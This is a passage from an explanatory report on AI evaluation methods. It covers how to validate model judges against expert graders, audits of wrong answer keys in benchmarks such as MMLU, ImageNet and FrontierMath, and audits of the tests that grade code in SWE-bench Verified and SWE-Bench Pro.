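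The maintainers rejected patches for problems the tests missed. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which tests aren't meant to detect. Others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the issue, so they shouldn't have passed the tests. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models, so the choice of grader also affects how the models compare.

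The tests could also reject valid solutions. OpenAI notes that tests written for one particular change can be too strict for other solutions. METR checked the 31 patches that had failed, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. That is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out a rate as high as about 19% of issues.

METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The evidence for this difference in growth is much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release, and it reverses for one of the three projects.

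The same check would help with a standard like Epoch AI's. Suppose experienced employees' work were graded blind against the same rubric. If it met 90% of the criteria, a model at 82% would be 8 points below a typical employee. If it met all of them, the gap would be 18 points.

### How to validate a model judge

Expert grading is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so evaluators often use a model judge instead. Before relying on the judge, they need a sample of work that several experts have labelled independently. They can then compare how often the judge agrees with an expert to how often two experts agree with each other. This comparison is needed to interpret the judge's score, because 70% agreement would be poor on arithmetic but about as good as possible on slide design.

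GDPval's graders can prefer the model's work, prefer the professional's, or call a tie, which counts as half an agreement with either preference. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time on average, and the automatic grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as only 5% below the experts' rate, but a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The automatic grader scored about 16 points above 50%, roughly a quarter less than the experts' margin of about 21 points.

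Another way to interpret the gap is to convert agreement into accuracy. Suppose every comparison has a right verdict, there are no ties, and each expert independently finds the right verdict with probability a. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 71% then implies that each expert is right with probability a of about 82%. An automatic grader that is right with probability b agrees with an expert at a rate of ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), so agreement of 66% implies that b is about 75%. The grader would be wrong in 25% of comparisons and an expert in 18%, a gap of 7 percentage points, compared with 5 points between the agreement rates. The exact numbers are unreliable because the assumptions are too simple, mainly in ignoring that experts are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

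Comparing judge-expert agreement with agreement between experts is fair only if the evaluator measures both in the same way. A common mistake is to measure the judge's agreement with the experts' majority vote, then compare it with the agreement between individual experts. Suppose three experts and a judge are each right 80% of the time, independently. Two experts agree 68% of the time, and so do the judge and any one expert. But the majority vote is right about 90% of the time, so the judge agrees with it 74% of the time. The judge then appears six points better than the experts, although it is equally accurate. HealthBench's measure avoids this by comparing both the judge and each physician with individual physicians.

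A single average can also hide low agreement on particular models. Experts and the automatic grader agreed most on GDPval's weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. GPT-4o beat the professional in only 12.5% of comparisons, so if there were no ties, a grader that always chose the professional would agree with the experts on GPT-4o 87.5% of the time. A validation sample full of weak models therefore makes a grader look more reliable than it will be on stronger models.

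The subject matters as well. In Fiedler's comparison of two small models, both judges' Youden's J (1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a useless one) varied with the subject and the model:

| Judge | Subject | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
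| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, Gemma 4 31B treated the two models almost equally as a judge. In biology, it was close to useless on one model's answers and moderately good on the other's, a difference that validation on mathematics alone would miss. Its relationship to Gemma 3 doesn't explain this, since Mistral Large had the same difficulty. A judge should therefore be checked separately on each combination of model and task type where its verdicts will matter.

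These checks need a lot of expert labour. With 100 labelled comparisons and agreement of 70%, the margin of error is about 9 points, too wide to detect a gap like the one in GDPval. Checking seven models in nine sectors of the economy, with 100 comparisons for each combination, would take 6,300 comparisons. Each comparison takes an hour or more, so an evaluator might as well have the experts do the grading. A practical compromise is to concentrate labels on the strongest models and the types of task that decide the ranking, and make no claims about the other combinations.

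### Known biases of model judges

One well-documented bias is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own work or that of related models. GDPval's automatic grader, which OpenAI developed, agreed less with the experts when it assessed strong OpenAI models. Some decline is expected, because strong work is harder to grade and the experts also agreed less with one another about it. But the grader came closest to the experts' own rate of agreement on models from other developers, which suggests an additional problem with grading OpenAI's models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses.

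An evaluator can check whether a judge's errors favor particular models by calculating each model's win rate according to the judge and according to the experts on the same comparisons. Low agreement alone doesn't show this. If the judge gives a related model 45% and the experts give it 40%, while both give an unrelated model 40%, the judge is adding five percentage points to the related model's win rate. Using several judges from different developers makes this kind of bias easier to spot.

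Epoch AI's November study found self-preference in a setting closer to ordinary work, where Hong reports that models preferred their own output to better human work. If those models had done the grading, they could have hidden the shortfall that Epoch AI's staff found by hand. Self-preference could also affect the work itself, because an agent that overrates its first draft may not revise it. The study found that models relied on their first attempts in research tasks.

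One judge can also be more lenient than another, even when both agree well with experts. *MeditronFO* compared Gemma-4-31B's scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with the scores OpenAI published with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Gemma gave scores that were 6.9 points higher on the full HealthBench and 11.6 points higher on its hard subset, but 6.4 points lower on a subset that uses only consensus criteria. Differences in how the two teams ran the model could account for part of these gaps. Because the difference changes direction, subtracting a constant can't convert one judge's scores into the other's. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same judge has graded them, and doesn't compare its scores with published ones.

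This seriously limits comparisons of HealthBench scores from different sources. A team could report a gain of nearly 12 points on the hard subset by changing only the judge. Gemma is not necessarily the less accurate judge, since it agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another. Two graders can both fall within the range of expert opinion and still produce quite different average scores.

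Some errors come from limits on what a judge can see or do. Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of GDPval's 220 tasks as ungradable by their automatic grader. The grader had no internet access, could run only one programming language and had difficulty with non-speech audio. Missing fonts also made some documents look different to the grader than they would on a client's computer. Excluding such tasks is sensible, but it means the 65.7% agreement figure describes only tasks the grader was suited to.

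Judges may also favour whichever answer they see first, or the longer one. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 60% of pairs of equal quality, and the evaluator always shows the professional's work first. A model that is as good as the professional then wins only 40% of the time. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this error. Length is harder to correct for because a longer answer may be better. An evaluator can check whether the judge prefers longer answers more often than experts do on the same pairs.

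### When experts disagree or the model may be better

Validation treats the experts' verdict, often called the gold label, as the truth. This works well when experts nearly always agree. When they don't, the meaning of the label depends on why they disagree.

Some disagreements between graders are due to mistakes, such as when one grader overlooks a wrong figure in a spreadsheet and another notices it. More graders, more time or a discussion would usually settle these, and a majority vote is then a better gold label than a single opinion. Other disagreements occur because experts see the same things but have different standards. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, yet on average they judged those patches to be 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR attributes part of the difference to subjective judgement about the final details. Adding more maintainers would give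 a more precise estimate of how many would accept a patch, but it wouldn't reveal a correct answer that the first ones had missed.

When experts disagree about standards, reporting how they split is more honest than forcing a single label. If three of five experts would accept a piece of work, a judge that rejects it is wrong under a majority label, even though two experts would also have rejected it. Scoring the judge against each expert gives it credit for two agreements out of five. No judge can agree with more than three of the five on that item, so the evaluator should account for this maximum before blaming the judge for the disagreements.

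Agreement becomes even less informative if a judge may be better than the experts. In the simple model of GDPval's grading, each expert is right about 82% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with an expert in only about 82% of cases. The expert's mistakes in the other 18% would look like the judge's. An agreement rate above 82% would suggest that the judge had learned to copy the experts' mistakes.

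Unreliable graders also make it harder to recognise a model whose work is better than a professional's. If experts pick the better piece 82% of the time, a model that beats the professional on every task has a win rate of 82%, and one that is better on 70% of tasks has a win rate of about 63%. The same errors help weak models, and would give a model that is worse on every task a win rate of 18%. GPT-4o's win rate was only 12.5%, so the experts' accuracy can't be constant. Graders probably become less accurate as the model's work gets closer in quality to the professional's.

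When Patwardhan and colleagues rechecked GPT-5's losses, 23% of the new ratings reversed the original result. They note that ordinary disagreement between experts would produce roughly this rate. The reversals don't prove that GPT-5 was really better on nearly a quarter of the tasks it lost. Patwardhan and colleagues rechecked only losses, and a second opinion would presumably have reversed some of GPT-5's wins too. An evaluator would have to recheck both wins and losses to estimate how often a model is truly ahead.

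Once a model meets every criterion in a rubric, its score can't show further improvement, and a better approach that the rubric's author never considered may even lose points. Blind comparison has no such limit, and Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the professionals' work with that of increasingly strong models as the systems under test improve. This would still show which of two models the experts prefer, but not whether they can recognise the better work, which becomes less certain as both models move beyond what the experts could have produced themselves.

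Evaluators can sometimes grade work by its outcome instead of relying on opinion. The experts who predicted which web page designs would do better with real visitors were no better than chance, so a judge trained to agree with them would have learned very little about what works. The visitors' behaviour provided a gold label independent of anyone's taste. Similarly, evaluators can compare a forecast with later events or repeat a disputed calculation. They have to rely on expert opinion when the results of the work take years to appear, or when its value depends on what the client wants. In those cases, evaluators can at least ask each expert to identify the specific claim or choice on which the expert and the model disagree, and give the expert the time and tools to check it.

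## Audits of answer keys

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues audited ten common test sets. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?*, they showed that label errors can change the ranking of models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, contain errors. The estimate came from a sample designed to represent every subject, and the paper released its rechecked questions as MMLU-Redux.

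Fault rates varied widely between subjects. In virology, 57% of the examined questions were faulty, including 33% with a wrong answer in the key, 14% that were unclear, and 4% with more than one correct answer. In logical fallacies and college chemistry, more than 20% of the questions were faulty. A virology score on the original questions is therefore a poor measure of a model's knowledge of virology.

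### Relabelling every item

The most thorough way to audit a key is to have people answer every item again. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues did this for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They trained seven annotators and gave each one groups of related categories. The annotators studied the images in a category and wrote a working definition of it. They then drew a box around each object that stood out, with suggestions from image-recognition models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several categories, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet category.

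Careful relabelling still misses errors. Annotators learned that a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder only when a reverse image search led to a wildlife biologist in Utah. In an earlier case study by the same group, annotators reviewed difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with them. About half the time, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. The annotators also repeatedly encountered questions that the rules didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The team is now checking the images a second time under the final rules.

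Annotators can also share a bias. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had at least 11 people judge the category of each object in four image collections. The annotators first saw a proposed category, which people tend to accept when they are unsure. Their answers, compared with a small set collected without proposals, showed a clear bias in some collections and little or none in others. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, relabelling reduced the share of visible objects without a label from 41.5% to 11.6%.

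The error rate also depends on what the auditors count as an error. *Hard or Mislabeled?*, by Haolin Guo, compares the new ImageNet labels with an earlier relabelling in which people accepted or rejected categories proposed by models. After setting aside uncertain images, Guo found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to the new labels and 15.7% according to the earlier ones. The two relabellings gave the same verdict on the original label for only 86% of images.

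Auditors sometimes have to define the categories in an answer key themselves. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages released through lawsuits against tobacco companies. Models sort the pages into 16 categories, such as letters and memos, but the makers of the dataset never published criteria for these categories. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote their own criteria and reviewed every page. They put the label error rate at about 10.5%, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Some of the pages they counted as errors may be borderline cases that the original labellers judged by different criteria.

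### Screening models' results for suspicious items

Fully relabelling a large benchmark is expensive. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 questions. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* proposes detecting flawed items efficiently instead of checking every one by hand. Statistical screens of this kind search models' results for odd patterns.

Strong models normally get a sound question right more often than weak models do. If the right answer is B but the key lists C, strong models choose B and are almost always marked wrong, while weak models that guess among four options match the key about a quarter of the time. A program can detect this reversed pattern without understanding the question. The same pattern can expose a faulty grader. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a benchmark whose key listed "$5" and whose grader rejected "5 dollars" and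 "$5.00".

This kind of screen can't assess questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong, because it relies on differences between models' results. A trick question that mainly strong models get wrong can also look like a question with a wrong key. Difficulty alone is a weaker clue. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found that questions flagged in the MMLU-Redux review averaged 1.86 on a scale of difficulty for models, compared with −0.10 for the others, but many sound questions are hard too.

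Automatic error detectors that do well at finding deliberately corrupted labels may do poorly on real errors. When Penquitt and colleagues tested such detectors on real errors that relabelling had uncovered, the detectors missed many and raised many false alarms. Real errors are presumably harder to detect because somebody once found the wrong label plausible.

### When strong models agree against the key

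Another approach is to review the questions on which strong models all agree on an answer that differs from the key. In a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 69 questions.

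The MMLU-Redux review had already found wrong keys for 34 of the 69 disputed questions. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more wrong keys and left six cases unresolved. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer. One disputed question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because GDP counts only domestic production.

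The method also works on a small scale. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Among 73 questions from three exams, the review found two wrong keys, both in a high school exam. The other questions reviewed were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the model couldn't see.

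Models often make the same mistakes, which weakens their agreement as evidence that an answer key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with the 26–27% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Wrong keys explain some of the overlap, since two models that are both right will give the same "wrong" answer, but shared misconceptions probably explain much of the rest.

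The weight that unanimity deserves also depends on how difficult the questions are. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. When all eight agreed, their shared answer differed from the key in 13.4% of cases on MedQA, a standard test, and in 79.0% on the much harder MedXpertQA. Presumably, far more of the MedXpertQA disagreements come from mistakes by the models than from errors in the key.

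Models need new evidence to reconsider an answer. Telling them to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous votes, but giving them retrieved evidence against their answer overturned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong votes and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones.

Requiring unanimity also misses many errors. The questions that Yue and Vance used included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. The 12 models unanimously contradicted only 34 of them, so this test would have missed the other 51 (60%). A single model breaks the unanimity if it gives the key's wrong answer, either because it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key or because it saw the key in training. If every model gives that answer, there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

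### Why suspicious items cannot give the overall error rate

Yue and Vance confirmed wrong keys in 63 of the 69 questions they flagged, or 91%. That figure covers only flagged questions, so it overstates the error rate of MMLU as a whole. Dividing 63 by all 5,406 questions gives 1.2%, which is too low because it counts every unflagged key as correct.

MMLU-Redux provides a separate list of errors, which allows a rough correction. The 12 models unanimously opposed 34 of its 85 corrected keys, or 40%. If they also opposed 40% of the wrong keys that the reviewers had not found, their 63 confirmed detections imply about 158 wrong keys (63/0.4), or 2.9% of the questions. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. The 2.9% estimate would be too low if the errors easiest for reviewers to find are also those on which models most often agree. It is well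 below 6.49%, partly because that figure also includes unclear questions and questions with several right answers.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) similarly warns against treating the number of flagged questions as an error rate. Its researchers checked three GPQA Diamond questions by hand and found independent evidence that the key was wrong for only one. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option more than once.

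A better estimate requires checking a random sample of the questions that looked fine. *From Small to Large* (2026) included such a control group in an audit of medical questions. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, did not see the models' answers or why each question was selected. It answered each question itself before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined every key the auditor had flagged.

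| Group of questions | Keys examined | Flags that stood | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models wrong | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All 12 models right (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Errors appear to be much rarer among questions that all the models get right, but the control group of 60 questions is too small to rule them out. When a random sample of n questions contains no errors, the true error rate is unlikely to be above about 3/n, which is 5% here. If all the models had answered the same 2,000 questions correctly, up to about 100 of those keys could still be wrong. Lowering the limit to 1% would require a random sample of about 300 questions with no errors.

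The auditor could also share the models' misconceptions. If a wrong key matches a popular mistake, Claude may make the same mistake and approve the key. The second review doesn't settle this, since it covered only flagged questions. It rejected just 11 of the 136 flags, which could mean that the first judgements were good or that both reviewers had the same blind spots. If human experts rechecked a random sample from each group, it would help tell these explanations apart.

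### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong keys

Keeping only the items that current models fail also raises the share of wrong answer keys. Guo measured this effect on ImageNet, using relabelled images to identify wrong original labels. All 66 classifiers in the main group misclassified the same 1,892 images. Of these, 61% had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

The concentration follows from a simple formula:

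share wrong after filtering = share wrong before filtering × c/f

Here f is the share of all images that pass the filter, and c is the share of mislabelled images that pass. In this case f was 3.8% and c was about 21%, so the share of wrong labels rose from 11.1% to 0.111 × 0.21/0.038, or 61%. Fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images passed. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of images kept, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of 1.34 to 1.49. A developer wants images that have one correctly labelled object and in which no model named anything that was actually there, but only 11% of the 1,892 images were of this kind.

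Published benchmarks can have the same problem. ImageNet-Hard started with images that a model had misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. It removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were unreliable. Guo's audit suggests a higher figure. Among the images taken from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. Among those from other sources, an annotator who couldn't see the stored labels found that 41% had no correct label, and correcting for errors the annotator had missed raised the estimate to 57%.

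A failure filter doesn't always have this result. In ImageNet-A, another set of images that a model had misclassified, Guo estimated that 10% of labels were wrong (95% interval 5% to 16%), about the same as in ImageNet. After the filter, people selected clear images of single objects, and the dataset covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Both choices may have reduced label errors. Guo also cites a lower bound of 5.8% for ImageNet-A from an earlier study by Volkov and colleagues of benchmarks derived from ImageNet.

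Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of specialist questions, included only questions that the models of the time had failed. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, examined the benchmark's chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The benchmark's makers then had experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health, and reported that the experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18%. The two rates measure different things, because a paper can contradict an answer that a specialist would still defend. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

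### How FrontierMath's errors came to light

Early estimates of error rates can be far too low. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark it later used in its team competition, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. Models had together solved 165 of 290 problems (57%) at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that further attempts would never raise this above 70%. It allowed 10% for errors and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time.

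Epoch AI chose ten unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none of them, which seemed to support this conclusion, but a model can also fail every attempt because the answer key is wrong.

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the 290 problems, or about 97. In October, 125 problems had been unsolved. Errors could therefore account for at most about three quarters of the unsolved problems, and the share would be lower if some flags were mistaken or models had solved some of the faulty problems anyway. Even so, wrong keys and other faults probably explain much of the benchmark's apparent difficulty.

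After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that June, in which it corrected 135 problems and removed 12 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). These were 42% of the 350 problems listed in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The share was slightly lower in Tier 4, the hardest section (19 of 50 problems, or 38%), than in the easier tiers (128 of 300, or 43%). However, Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 elsewhere, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

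The revision made much higher scores possible. If correct answers were marked wrong on all 19 faulty problems, a model that solved every sound problem in the old Tier 4 would have scored only 62%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected version, or 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of it, so its developers may have been more familiar with some of the problems than other developers were.

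GPT-6 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The result is also evidence that the problem's answer key is correct, because FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, and a model is very unlikely to match a wrong key by luck. A match on a multiple-choice test doesn't provide the same assurance, because a guess among four options matches any key a quarter of the time.

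### How far corrections change scores and rankings

In several audits, correcting the key changed scores by less than the number of errors would suggest:

| Benchmark and audit | Correction | Change in scores | Change in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Yue and Vance | 61 keys changed to the models' shared answer (calculated here from their counts) | +1.1 points for all 12 models | None |
| Medical questions, *From Small to Large* | 125 flagged questions removed | +2 to +3 points for all 12 models | One tied pair separated |
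| ImageNet, Volkov and colleagues | New labels for all images | Up to +1.2 points for supervised classifiers, +5 to +6 for multimodal language models | Language models gain on classifiers |
| ImageNet-Hard (images from ImageNet), *Hard or Mislabeled?* | Models scored against the objects actually present | 1.0 point for the best model (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2) | Top-ten models move by up to 2 places |

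The order of models on MMLU stayed stable because Yue and Vance selected questions on which all 12 models gave the same answer, so a correction raises every score equally. An audit can show whether wrong keys affect the ranking only if it includes questions on which models disagree. The medical audit included such questions, and the order of its 12 models still barely changed.

Under ImageNet's new labels, multimodal language models gain several points relative to conventional classifiers. Classifiers trained on the original labels probably learned some of the same mistakes, so they lose points on some corrected labels and gain points on others. Part of the language models' gain comes from accepting any of the objects in an image that shows several, rather than from correcting errors. Volkov and colleagues therefore also test models on crops that each contain one labelled object.

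RVL-CDIP provides stronger evidence that models can learn a benchmark's mistakes. The best published accuracy is 98.8%, even though about 10.5% of the labels are wrong by Larson and Leach's criteria. If the test set has the same error rate, the model gives the same wrong answer as the label on at least 9.3% of test pages, so its true accuracy is at most 90.7%. The training set contains the same kinds of errors, and 35.2% of test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in it.

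Most of the pages also carry identification codes from the lawsuits, and a classifier that used only these codes was right 69% of the time. Removing the codes lowered a leading model's accuracy by 11 points. When Larson and Leach fixed all the defects together and retrained 13 models, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. This modest rise is a net effect, because correct labels tend to raise scores by making the task more consistent, while removing the duplicates and codes tends to lower them by taking away shortcuts. An audit that fixed only the labels, or only the duplicates, could have misrepresented what the models can do.

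Audits that start from models' failures have a similar bias. They can change a fail to a pass or remove it, but they miss any wrong key that the models happened to match. Suppose a model passes 900 of 1,000 questions, 20 of them only because its wrong answer matched a wrong key. Another 30 of its 100 failures are correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the key. Correcting only those 30 raises its score from 90% to 93%, but its true accuracy is 91%. Auditors can avoid this by also checking a random sample of the questions that models pass.

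## Audits of the tests that grade code

Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, so coding benchmarks can't rely on a single stored answer. They run tests on the model's code instead, and a badly chosen test can distort scores as much as a wrong answer key. The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of 2,294 real software issues, and from its successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

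### How hidden tests grade a patch

Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's developers resolved it with a pull request, a set of changes that contains both the new code and tests for it. An agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the benchmark grades an agent's patch with two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second set passes both before and after the developers' fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

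Grading code with tests works well when the tests check exactly what the issue describes. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, a user reported that a function crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1). The test checks that the function now handles that expression, so any correct fix passes. But developers write tests to check their own fix, not every possible fix. OpenAI sorts the resulting defects into four types.

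Overly strict tests require a particular implementation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of pylint-4551. In that issue, a user asked that a tool for drawing diagrams of code show each variable's type. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If a patch produces correct diagrams but has no function with that name, the tests stop with an import error before checking any diagrams.

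Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce. The task sympy-18199 is based on a pull request that fixed three problems in a function for solving equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. The tests cover all three, but the task describes only one, that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

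Incorrect code can pass tests that have low coverage. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a new way of passing a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the developers' code converts every password to text first. The original tests try only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, although they fail on a numeric password.

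A prompt is misleading when it contradicts the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

Low-coverage tests cause false passes, and the other three defects cause false fails. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix, which allows more false passes because the grader can miss damage that a patch does elsewhere.

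### From 1,699 problems to 500, and back to 138

In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the SWE-bench problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a problem if any of the three gave a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major flaw. This removed 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

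GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the increase did not come only from reviewers keeping easier problems.

In June 2025, Epoch AI's reviewers still considered SWE-bench Verified fairly clean. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) checked 40 of the 85 problems that all of the top five submissions had failed, and found 14 invalid. If the other 45 were similar, about 30 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 6%, would be invalid. Extending the same rate to problems that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%. They were confident in a range of 5–10% partly because of the three-reviewer process. Epoch AI still cites that range on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

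OpenAI's own audit followed in February 2026. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems explained the slowdown. It selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of these problems, or about 82, had serious faults. About 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for unstated requirements, and 7 had other faults.

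OpenAI chose the sample for its difficulty, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the 500, still well above Epoch AI's range. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests must accept at least one solution that a model can find, but some could also accept incorrect ones.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) later screened all 500 tasks for overly strict tests, including tests for unstated requirements. Two model judges from different developers were given each issue and its tests, and a task was flagged only if both judged that some reasonable fix would fail. The pair flagged 89% of tasks already known to be faulty and 4% of those known to be sound. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%).

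The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them had solved. A sample of hard tasks therefore looks much worse than the benchmark as a whole. OpenAI's 16% may also be too low, but Aggarwal and Hu tested their judges only on clear-cut cases, so the judges' accuracy on borderline ones is unknown.

### The audit of the replacement

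In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 longer tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Each task adds a written list of requirements to the issue, which should leave less to guess. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code to see whether a missing detail was obvious from the project's conventions, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers assessed each task, forming their own opinions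 before they saw the filter's analysis. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken, which is between the two results.

Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so both counts are complete only if the filter missed nothing. If the engineers had reviewed those tasks and judged 10% broken, the total would have been about 294, or 40% of the benchmark. The filter was probably worst at finding low-coverage tests, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests produce fewer failures.

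Two later reviews did cover every task in SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu applied their judges to the benchmark, and in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) had 23 engineers help repair it.

| Review | Tasks examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 286 flagged tasks | 200 broken (27% of all 731) |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | The same 286 | 249 broken (34%) |
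| Aggarwal and Hu, two model judges | All 731 | 258 with overly strict tests (35%) |
| Dan and colleagues, models and engineers | All 731 | 480 repaired or removed (66%) |

Of the 480 tasks that make up the 66%, 247 had their main problem in the grading software or its environment, and many of the changes only narrowed which tests the software ran. Another 21 had miscellaneous edits or no confirmed fault. The remaining 212, or 29% of all the tasks, had faults in the instructions or tests, which is close to OpenAI's estimate. But the two sets may contain different tasks, so the similar totals don't show that OpenAI's filter found most of the faults.

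An independent audit, posted online after the February recommendation, used Claude to analyse 100 randomly chosen tasks and judged SWE-Bench Pro to be much worse than Verified. It reported that lenient tests were the most common grading problem. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. In another, the developers wrote an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of", and the tests required solutions to repeat the mistake.

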